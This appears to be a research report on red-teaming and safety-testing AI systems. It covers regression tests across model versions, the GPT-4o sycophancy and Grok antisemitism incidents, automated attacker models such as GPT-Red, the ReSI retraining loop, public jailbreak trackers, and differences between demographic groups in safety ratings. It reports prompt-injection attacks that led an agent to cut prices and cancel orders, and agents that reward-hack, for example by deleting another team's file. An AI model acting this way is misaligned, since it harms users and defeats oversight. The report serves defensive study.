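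These results are too uncertain to show that almost half of all upgrades make agents less safe. With about 80 runs per model, the formula above gives a margin of error of roughly 11 points for the GPT pair and 16 for the Gemini pair. Li and colleagues calculated the uncertainty more carefully by repeatedly drawing random samples of the scenarios and comparing both versions on the same ones. Only the increases for Grok (between 11 and 35 points) and GPT (between 5 and 26) were clearly different from zero. Across nine comparisons, chance alone would produce about 0.5 false positives on average, so the Grok result is more reliable than the GPT result. In three other families, the rate did not clearly change, but the violations became less severe.

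The scenarios are artificial, and no human checked the judges' scores. However, the test is a cheap way to compare versions. Running it on all 21 models cost between $1,500 and $2,500, or about $100 per model.

### Better on average, worse in places

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, but it addresses the narrower question of whether language models write secure programs. It covers 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases per family. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, for a total of 380,800 programs. One test checked whether a program worked, and another ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

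In every model family, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose between the first release and the third. This doesn't necessarily reduce the share that work but are insecure, which a developer might happily accept, because the total share that work can rise by just as much. For Google's largest models, the total share that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that worked and were secure rose by about as much, which left 28% of programs working but insecure.

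Some weaknesses came back while the totals improved. In one task, the earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain text search. The newest ones used a more powerful kind of pattern matching, which lets an attacker submit a pattern that ties up the computer. Gemini 3.1 Pro often produced an arithmetic error that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost never made. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore advise companies that sell models to compare each version with its predecessor separately for each type of weakness. Developers who use the models should rerun their security checks whenever the model changes.

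There is also evidence of steady progress. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), later Claude and GPT models consistently violated fewer safety rules than earlier ones, though the trend was less regular for Gemini and Qwen. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for the latest Claude and GPT models, nor for their predecessors Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, so it can't register a change in success rate from 3% to 8%.

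Sometimes the test changes along with the system. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how much attacks raise the share of unsafe responses. The increase was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. The models, prompts, attacks and judges all differed between the two versions, and the benchmark's documentation warns against reading the smaller increase as improved safety.

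### Do old attacks work on new versions?

In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) propose keeping successful attacks in a growing collection for regression tests on later versions. Mitra tested how many such attacks carry over by replaying those from each Gemma generation on the other three. Only 1.4% to 7.9% drew harmful content, and the rate was lowest against the fourth generation, at 1.4% to 2.8%.

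The earlier version of Mitra's paper put transfer to the third generation at about 45%, but it counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success. This inflated the transfer figures by a factor of 6 to 16, far more than it inflated the success rates on the original targets. The models often went along with an old attack without producing anything dangerous. Mitra's figures come from one family of fairly small models, so they may not hold for the leading systems. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that in a follow-up on a newer GPT model, four older attacks failed completely, while the paper's own attack remained partly effective.

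Low transfer makes regression tests easy to misread. Suppose Google's engineers had tested the third Gemma generation only by replaying attacks found against the second. The success rate would have dropped from 19.0% to at most 7.9%, and the new model would have looked much safer. But a new search against it succeeded 33.7% of the time. The replay is biased against the old model, since the search kept only attacks that worked on it. Almost any change to the model, good or bad, will make some of those attacks fail.

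Stored attacks are still worth replaying. At Mitra's rates, 14 to 79 out of 1,000 would work on the new version, and outsiders may already have copies. Replaying them can also show whether an old repair still works, but one replay is not enough. If the fault appears in one reply out of ten, a single replay will miss it 90% of the time. Using the formula behind the rule of three with p = 0.1, a tester needs 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it.

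To learn whether a new version of a system is safer than the old one, engineers need inputs that nobody chose because they had worked against either version, such as Li and colleagues' 40 scenarios. To find faults that only the new version has, they need to run new attacks on it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports, including one that ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI estimated that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

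OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI tracked their ratings and how they used it. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users. None of the tests for the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged it and researchers at the company were already studying related problems. Some expert staff who spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good offline and A/B results and released the update.

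According to OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own made the model excessively agreeable when combined. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so the signal probably rewarded flattery. The A/B test also relied on users' reactions, so it was likely to miss the fault that the training had introduced.

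By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had seen from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

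The case supports repeated testing less than it first appears to. OpenAI repeated its tests on the new version, which passed. But it did not test for flattery, although public test sets for this already existed, and it gave too little weight to the people who had noticed something the tests did not measure.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

Users of the social network X can bring Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, into a discussion by mentioning its account. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI explained the incident in a series of posts on Grok's account. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, took these to be an official statement rather than something the chatbot had made up. The website *groks instructies* reproduces the text of xAI's explanation.

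According to xAI, the company updated code that ran before the language model at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, but the model itself did not change. The update added a set of retired instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI then experimented with the instructions and identified three lines that had caused the problem. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to reply like a human and be engaging, and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to add more hate speech to threads that were already full of it.

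The effect therefore depended on both the conversation and the instructions, and a test with polite posts might well have found nothing. xAI says it normally tests a new model first on its own and then as part of the complete system, with red teaming and a range of typical X users. It did not say whether the 7 July update went through any of these tests. After deleting the instructions, it ran a regression test based on the incident, simulating the threads that had triggered the behaviour and checking that Grok no longer joined in.

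The cause may be less clear than this account suggests. PolitiFact reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public system prompt over the preceding weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes another description from Musk, who said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI's experiments suggest that the old instructions were the cause, but the company did not publish the experiments in a form that outsiders could repeat.

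Grok had already engaged in Holocaust denial after an update on 14 May 2025. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and said it would add checks on Grok's prompts. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published, US lawmakers asked which tests xAI completes before an update goes live and whether it had followed a different process in May.

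xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it had none to give, so it searched the web. There it found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", as xAI explained in a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) quotes. The company adjusted the prompts again.

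## What does a continuous red-teaming programme consist of?

OpenAI and xAI wrote tests for the failures of GPT-4o and Grok only after the public had seen them. A continuous red-teaming programme does this kind of work routinely and tries to do most of it before users get hurt. For the hospital chatbot, the full loop might look like this:

1. Define the threats and the users. The hospital lists who will write to the chatbot, what could go wrong for them and which answers count as failures.
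2. Explore by hand. A pharmacist, a nurse and a few patients talk to the chatbot for several days without a script, and follow up anything that looks odd.
3. Confirm each failure. A second person sends the same input again, perhaps 20 times, and notes how often the failure appears and with which model version, system prompt and tools. A clinician decides whether the answer was really dangerous.
4. Store the failure as a regression test, with the input, the settings, a description of an acceptable answer and the number of replays.
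5. Vary it automatically. A language model rewrites the conversation with other medicines, ages, spellings and languages. The engineers put some of these variations away unread.
6. Fix the cause, which may lie in the database, the system prompt, the filter or the model's training.
7. Rerun everything, including the unread variations and several hundred ordinary requests. A chatbot that refuses to discuss any medicine would never recommend a wrong dose, but it would be useless.
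8. Release in stages, first to staff, then to one clinic, then to everyone, and keep the old version ready.
9. Collect reports from patients and nurses, and pay outsiders a bounty for new failures.
10. Test again whenever one of a list of stated triggers occurs.

A program can replay stored failures, generate variations and send ordinary requests overnight after every change, even a one-line edit to the system prompt. People have to decide what counts as harm, explore by hand, choose the fix and approve the release. Exploring by hand matters partly because automated red teamers often repeat known attacks or come up with new ones that don't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. Confirming a failure takes both a program and a person, since a program can send an input 20 times but a person may be needed to judge whether a dose given in the answer is dangerous.

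The hospital needs hundreds of ordinary requests to detect a small rise in refusals. Suppose a fix raises the share of harmless questions that the chatbot refuses from 1% to 3%. Based on the margin of error for a difference between two rates, the engineers need about 400 questions per version to distinguish that change from chance. With 50 questions per version, the margin is almost 6 percentage points, so they could easily miss it.

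It helps to write the triggers down in advance, because in a busy month there is always a reason to skip a test. The hospital's list might be:

| What happened | What the hospital runs |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the system prompt, a filter or a tool | Stored tests and ordinary requests |
| The supplier changes the model | The same, plus a new automated search and several days of exploration by hand |
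| The chatbot gets a new language or a new group of patients | The whole loop, starting with the list of threats |
| A patient comes to harm, or someone publishes a new attack | The reported input and variations on it, the same day |
| Nobody has noticed a change for three months | All the automated tests and a day of exploration by hand |

An agent that rewrites its own memory needs a further trigger, such as every 100 updates.

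### What developers do

OpenAI has worked with outside red teamers on its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that exercises with people take a long time to design and run, and produce too few successful attacks to train a model on. OpenAI therefore trained a language model, also called GPT-Red, to attack its other models, mostly with prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email, a web page or other material that an agent reads, to make the agent do something its user never asked for.

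*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacking model GPT-Red was trained. In each round, the training software picks an ordinary task, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal such as leaking private data. GPT-Red tries out attacks on a defending model, reads the replies and submits its best attempt. It is rewarded if the attack succeeds within the rules, and the defender is rewarded if it resists and still finishes the task. With only one defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders pushed it to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

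OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on scenarios from a public competition, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. It broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, against 13% for the humans. Part of this lead comes from testing attacks on the target first. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without such testing, and much better with it. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

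OpenAI used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used attacks by earlier versions of GPT-Red to train several models before it. One class of attack that an early version discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked for needless refusals, because a model that does less is harder to attack but no more useful, and found that ordinary capabilities were unaffected.

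Some testing takes place on products already in use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red teaming of a browser agent after its release, intended to find and fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them. GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

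Microsoft's red team relies more on people, although it has also built PyRIT, a toolkit for automated attacks. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 language models in a "break-fix" cycle. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) cites this as a case in which new techniques still worked after several rounds. OpenAI can retrain its own models against whatever GPT-Red finds, whereas the fix for many of Microsoft's products is made outside the model, as it was for the video-processing product.

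A trigger can also come from outside the company. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not tell its users apart by citizenship. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the reason was a cybersecurity jailbreak that has since been addressed. Users got the model back on 1 July. A hospital whose chatbot ran on Fable 5 would have had to go without it for almost three weeks or switch to another model. The other model would have needed testing too, which is better done before an emergency.

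### Automating the loop

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for recursive safety improvement, automates most of the loop. In each round, three automated methods attack the current model with harmful requests, and the software keeps the attacks that succeed. It then does short trial runs, each combining one source of attacks with one method of safety training. Up to two of the most promising combinations go on to full training, and the language model GPT-4o helps adjust them when the results are disappointing.

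A retrained version replaces the current model only if it passes three checks. Let M₀ be the original model, Mₜ the current one and M′ the candidate. Let ASR be the attack success rate, BC the share of harmless requests that a model fully answers, and IF its score for following instructions. The candidate must satisfy

ASR(M′) < ASR(Mₜ),

BC(M′) ≥ BC(M₀) − 0.03,

IF(M′) ≥ IF(M₀) − 0.03.

The last two conditions compare the candidate with the original model rather than with its predecessor. This is sensible because if each version only had to stay within 3 percentage points of the one before, the model could lose 15 points over five rounds without failing a check.

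In one case, the software retrained the model Qwen on a larger set of attacks. The retrained model scored 92% for instruction-following on 50 prompts, against 98% for the original, and failed. After a further stage of training, it passed with a score of 96%, and the success rate of one difficult type of attack had fallen from 26% to 4%.

Zheng and colleagues ran ReSI on four models. They then tested the results with X-Teaming, an automated attack that adapts over several turns of conversation and had played no part in the training:

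| | X-Teaming success, before | After | Harmless requests answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 27.7% | 96.0% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% | 37.7% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 64.8% | 43.4% | 88.4% | 85.6% |

The average attack success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Zheng and colleagues attacked leading models in the same way, and the attacks succeeded 56.69% of the time against the most resistant of them, GPT-5.6-Luna.

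These effects are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them, even though each figure comes from a single run. The finer details are less reliable. The checks on harmless requests and instructions used only 50 prompts each, so a candidate could pass or fail because of one or two prompts. Those prompts and the requests for one of the attacks also overlap with the final tests, so the software selected its models partly on the material later used to test them. GPT-4o helped to steer the search and also scored the replies. Only the top score on its five-point scale counted as a success, and a reply with explicitly prohibited content could still get a four.

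The checks also missed a drop in Ministral's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 71.2% to 66.2%. ReSI's acceptance rule doesn't measure reasoning, so the software could not reject the model for it. The hospital would have the same problem if its ordinary requests covered questions about medicines but not, say, converting a child's weight into a dose.

For all four models, the loop ended after one to three accepted rounds because no further candidate passed. X-Teaming still worked between 17% and 43% of the time, so a model may still have failures when the loop stops producing improvements.

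### Public trackers

A small organisation can't run anything like GPT-Red, but outsiders now test many models soon after release and publish the results. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, runs the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend on automated search to find a universal jailbreak. In July 2026 the estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one, if one exists, would cost over $14,000.

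These prices assume an attacker who combines known tricks at random. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of 500 combinations chosen by experts. The experts' gains were mostly in areas where random search had already succeeded, so random search may be good enough to show where a model is weak, but not how weak it is. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, though these are often more powerful.

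The security company Gray Swan launched another tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models, with a changelog. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. In one, an agent whose job was to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. The rate of cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that models with published weights did worst overall in Gray Swan's tests.

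Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This makes the scores harder to game but also harder for anyone else to check. It gets new attacks from public competitions with prize money. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The most resistant model's safeguards failed in 0.3% of attempts.

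凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that the evaluation platform Arena published a ranking of agents in the same week. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox without internet access. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, and 28.8% of the requests succeeded at least once in five tries. The weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs, and 68.3% of the requests succeeded at least once. If every request had the same 44.2% chance of success on each try, about 95% of them would have succeeded within five tries. So this model refuses some requests fairly reliably and complies with others almost every time. Engineers can therefore learn more from a list of the requests that usually succeed than from the average.

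In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking some action. A judge that reads only the final message would count these cases as successes for the safeguards. The hospital's regression tests therefore have to record what an agent does with its tools as well as what it tells the patient.

A model can do well in this kind of ranking by refusing every request. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that guards against this by scoring both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. The hospital could use such trackers to choose a supplier and treat a sharp drop in its model's score as a trigger, but they won't show whether its own chatbot confuses two brand names.

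### Do fixes only stop known attacks?

Wallace and colleagues say that models trained on a limited set of attacks quickly overfit, learning to resist those attacks but remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. In ReSI's comparisons, for example, an earlier safety-training method called A3 cut the success rate of a familiar kind of attack on Ministral from 85% to 20%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which the training did not include, fell only from 100% to 96%. An engineer who tested only the familiar attacks would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

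Grok shows a similar pattern across versions. FAR.AI's experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, while results in the other four areas stayed level or got worse. A fix focused on biology would produce this result, but the *AI Security Leaderboard* gives no cause.

The objection holds for many fixes, but not all. ReSI brought the same Ministral model down to 28% on X-Teaming. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded agentic coding, in which an agent works on files and software, from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted these unseen attacks and tasks between 50% and 89% of the time, so the training did generalise, though many attacks still succeeded.

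Some of OpenAI's other figures are weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but OpenAI trained it against GPT-Red. The model also resists every attack that humans wrote for the 2025 competition, except one that OpenAI says the judge misgraded. But those people were attacking older models, so the result has the same bias as Mitra's replays of old attacks. A much better test would give new people, or a program from another developer, time to attack the repaired system. For the same reason, the hospital's engineers should leave some variations unread until the fix is ready.

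### Endless work and its price

The programme continues for as long as the system is in use, but each round can end, for example when three days of exploration by hand turn up no serious new failures. The hospital can also lengthen the gaps between rounds if little has changed. This is one answer to a sceptic who says that a programme which always finds another failure never makes anything safe.

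Security teams usually aim to make attacks expensive and to repair damage quickly, and they can get better at both even if testers always find new failures. FAR.AI's estimates express the expense of an attack in dollars. If finding a universal jailbreak with the same toolkit costs $58 for one version and $5,800 for the next, that is an improvement. To track repair speed, the hospital can record the time between a patient's report and a fix that passes all the tests.

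Costs vary widely. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it uses for the corresponding stage of training its own products, and Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes. Li and colleagues' comparison of agents cost about $100 per model, and a developer or a criminal could run a search like FAR.AI's for $58. Dheekonda and colleagues, who work for Dreadnode, say that the company's tool, in which an agent sets up and runs the attacks, cuts weeks of work to hours. Most of the saving is in writing and configuring attacks. A tool like this gives the hospital's clinicians more transcripts to judge, and their time is probably the most expensive item in the budget.

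The hospital can save money by leaving general attacks on the model to the supplier and the public trackers, and spend its own budget on what nobody else will test, such as its drug database and the button that calls a nurse.

### Security theatre

Feffer and Sinha's charge of security theatre is harder to answer, because a programme could carry out all ten steps and still be security theatre. In the cases they surveyed, the purpose of red teaming was often vague, and exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing and which decisions followed. If no result could have delayed the release, the exercise served mainly to reassure people. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's testers rightly suspected a problem, but the company released the model anyway.

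A developer can make the charge harder to sustain by stating before a test which results would block the release. It can also publish the number of attempts, the judge and the exact version tested along with the success rate, and let outsiders repeat part of the work. Reporting the number of failures found isn't enough, since it may rise because the testers have improved or because the system has got worse.

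A more informative figure is the share of serious failures that the team found before users did. The sycophantic GPT-4o and Grok's antisemitic posts would both count as misses. But this figure includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed. Engineers could avoid this problem by secretly planting faults in a test copy, such as swapped entries in the drug-interaction database, and counting how many the red team finds. If it finds 15 out of 20, it probably catches between half and nine-tenths of faults of that kind. Real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

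Some evidence suggests that testing leads to repairs. FAR.AI found that many leading models would try to persuade simulated users of harmful views, including extremist ones, when simply asked to, and it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that such attempts fell sharply in the companies' next versions, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points. The companies may already have been working on the problem, so this before-and-after comparison can't show that FAR.AI's findings caused the drop. A company with many similar products could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning some to continuous testing and the rest to a single round before release, then counting the serious failures that users report in each group.

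## Do people with different backgrounds judge the same output differently?

For *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), 104 people in the United States rated a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of these raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Only 36% of the 25 White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the reference.

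A developer who had asked only the White raters would probably not have recorded a failure. One conversation is weak evidence of a general difference, though. The observed gap of 34 percentage points is larger than the 95% margin of error, which is about 27 points for groups this small. But the same people rated 350 conversations. Even if Black and White raters judged everything alike, about 5% of the conversations, or 17, would show a gap outside the margin by chance.

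### Strict groups or strict people?

The conversation comes from DICES, a set of safety ratings that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. People tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies in conversations of up to five turns. In the part called DICES-350, every rater judged all 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A "yes" to any question counted as a rating of unsafe. In the larger part, DICES-990, people in India and the US gave 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, while most such datasets have only three to five per item.

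A person who is strict about one conversation is usually strict about the next, so ratings from the same person are not separate pieces of evidence. The Black and White raters gave 8,050 and 8,750 overall ratings in DICES-350. If these were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be only about 1.5 percentage points. Suppose instead that individuals within each group differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 20 points, so that one rater might call 15% of conversations unsafe and another 55%. The average of m raters then has a standard error of at least 20/√m points, however many conversations they rate, and the margin rises to about 12 points.

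A multilevel model keeps the effects of people and groups apart. In a simple version, the rating that rater i gives conversation j is

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + βGᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here β₀ is a baseline, Gᵢ is 1 if the rater belongs to the group in question and 0 otherwise, uᵢ is the rater's own strictness, vⱼ is the severity of the conversation, and εᵢⱼ is everything else. The model estimates how much u varies between raters. A group effect β is convincing only if it is larger than a few unusually strict raters could produce.

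Homan and colleagues fitted more elaborate models of this kind to ratings by 252 people across both parts of DICES. Once they held the other characteristics constant, neither race nor gender made a clear difference by itself, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely. An analysis that grouped them all as "Asian women" could have missed both effects. Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age, but they describe older raters as stricter in one part of the paper and younger raters as stricter in another.

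The lynching conversation is far from typical of DICES. It is about something done to one group in particular, and a rater's background may matter most in conversations like that.

### Raters from the group under attack

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge outputs about their own group differently from outsiders. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot. Software wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining up to five elements: which rule to get the chatbot to break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate, a topic the red teamer chose and, for the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, a target group defined by race, gender or both. Half of the attacks on a group came from its own members, and these were not significantly more or less successful than attacks by outsiders.

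A pool of 286 people rated the conversations. Two raters judged each one on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and explained their choice in writing. The raters normally belonged to the group that the attack targeted, but medical professionals and fact-checkers rated conversations in their own fields. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a third rating with reasons. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings.

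To measure the effect of matching, they also gave some of the conversations to out-group raters. The table shows how often each kind of rater thought the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if both kinds of rater judged alike.

| Rule | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
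| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Weidinger and colleagues give the combined out-group figure as 39% in their table and 30% in their prose, so it is uncertain. The table is probably closer. Out-group raters judged that 41% of conversations broke each rule taken separately, so the combined figure should also be about 41%, and a 15-point gap between in-group and out-group raters is not credible.

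The difference for hate speech is decent evidence, but weaker than its p-value suggests. The tests treated ratings as independent, although one strict person may have supplied many of them. In-group and out-group raters also mostly saw different conversations, since only 17% of the conversations in this comparison had ratings from both groups.

The written explanations suggest that the two groups of raters used different criteria, and that in-group raters were not simply stricter. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Suppose the hospital chatbot tells a Black woman in pain that she sounds strong enough to wait until morning. An out-group rater may read this as encouragement, while another Black woman may recognise a familiar excuse for leaving pain untreated. Out-group raters more often objected when a user said something hateful and the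 chatbot failed to contradict it. A panel of only in-group raters might let some of those cases pass.

### Thirty groups and a thousand pictures

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh et al., 2025) introduces DIVE, which extends this work to pictures. Its 637 raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. They judged 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the picture a model made from it, with about 32 ratings per pair. For each pair, raters scored on a five-point scale how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

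Rastogi and colleagues took the pairs from a public competition to find unsafe pictures, and favored those on which trained raters had disagreed. The reliability of the new ratings was only 0.24. Raters would probably agree more on an ordinary collection, because it would contain many pictures that nobody minds and some that everybody rejects.

Rastogi and colleagues report the differences between groups as probabilities, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no difference. If a random woman and a random man rate the same pair, the woman gives the higher harm score with a probability of 0.55. In 100 such comparisons, the woman's score would be higher in about 10 more comparisons than the man's. A Black rater gives a higher score than a White rater with a probability of 0.57, the largest gap between any two ethnic groups. The largest gap between generations is tiny, at 0.503.

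The gaps were smaller when people judged harm to others, at 0.52 for women over men and 0.53 for Black over White raters. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same study, gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 4. White raters averaged 0.77 for harm to themselves and 1.15 for harm to others, while Black raters averaged 1.2 for harm to themselves. A developer with mostly White raters could therefore get stricter scores just by asking them about harm to others instead of harm to themselves, but they might not pick out the same pictures as Black raters would.

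To find out whether a group has a shared view of its own, Rastogi and colleagues used the group association index, which Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GRASP*:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and outsiders.

Both kinds of agreement are corrected for chance, as in inter-rater reliability. A value of 1 means that members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. To test whether a higher value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the raters' demographic labels many times and count how often a random group scores as high.

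In DIVE, the index was 1.04 for women and 1.12 for Black raters. Among Black raters, it was 1.39 for Generation Z, 1.30 for millennials and 1.06 for older raters. In DICES-350, Prabhakaran and colleagues found the highest value for White men, at 1.26, mainly because they preferred "safe" by nearly three to one. Asian women scored 0.54, meaning they agreed with outsiders more than with one another.

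These results are a problem for developers who judge a team by how well its members agree. On DICES-350, a panel of White men would have looked more reliable than a mixed panel, but it would also have been quick to rate conversations as safe. The values below 1 give developers reason not to rely on one Asian woman to represent Asian women.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated the effect of changing the panel. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everybody else, and counted the pairs that the first panel would usually flag and the second would usually pass. For South Asian, Latino and Black raters, they found 24 to 28 such pairs among the 450 about bias, or roughly 6% for each group. A developer with an average panel would miss these pairs that the group would flag, even though the average differences in scores are small.

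### Can judge models stand in for diverse raters?

A judge model would be much cheaper than 637 human raters. Rastogi and colleagues gave a small Gemma model the same instructions as the raters and compared its scores with theirs. The average rank correlation was 0.024, where 1 means that both sets of scores put the pictures in the same order and about 0 means that they are unrelated. It rose to 0.23 when the prompt told the model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as an Asian woman of Generation X. Adding examples of human ratings brought no further improvement.

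That is still a weak correlation, which may be partly because each of the 30 groups supplied only about one rating per picture. Even a model that perfectly predicted a group's typical rating would often fail to predict the rating from the one member who judged the picture.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reports a similar test of four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. The models had to predict whether most raters from a given region would call a text unsafe. On the dataset with the widest range of countries, they were not consistently better than a program that always answers "unsafe". However, a model trained on human ratings was moderately good at finding texts on which people from different cultures disagree. A developer could use such a model to decide which outputs to send to a diverse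 human panel. Both studies used small models, and leading models may do better.

### Trained experts and ordinary people

Many developers have people trained in a written safety policy decide whether an output is safe. In their 2024 analysis, Rastogi and colleagues compared the diverse raters' judgments with those of five such experts per picture. For 25% of the pictures, most experts chose "safe" but the diverse raters found harm. The disagreement was greatest for pictures that showed bias. One rater, for example, objected that a secretary doesn't have to be a woman in make-up and pointed heels. For some violent pictures, only the experts saw a problem.

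In DICES-350, by contrast, the expert was usually the stricter judge. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert and the majority of ordinary raters disagreed on 34% of conversations. Only the expert said "unsafe" in 30% of conversations, and only the majority did in 4%.

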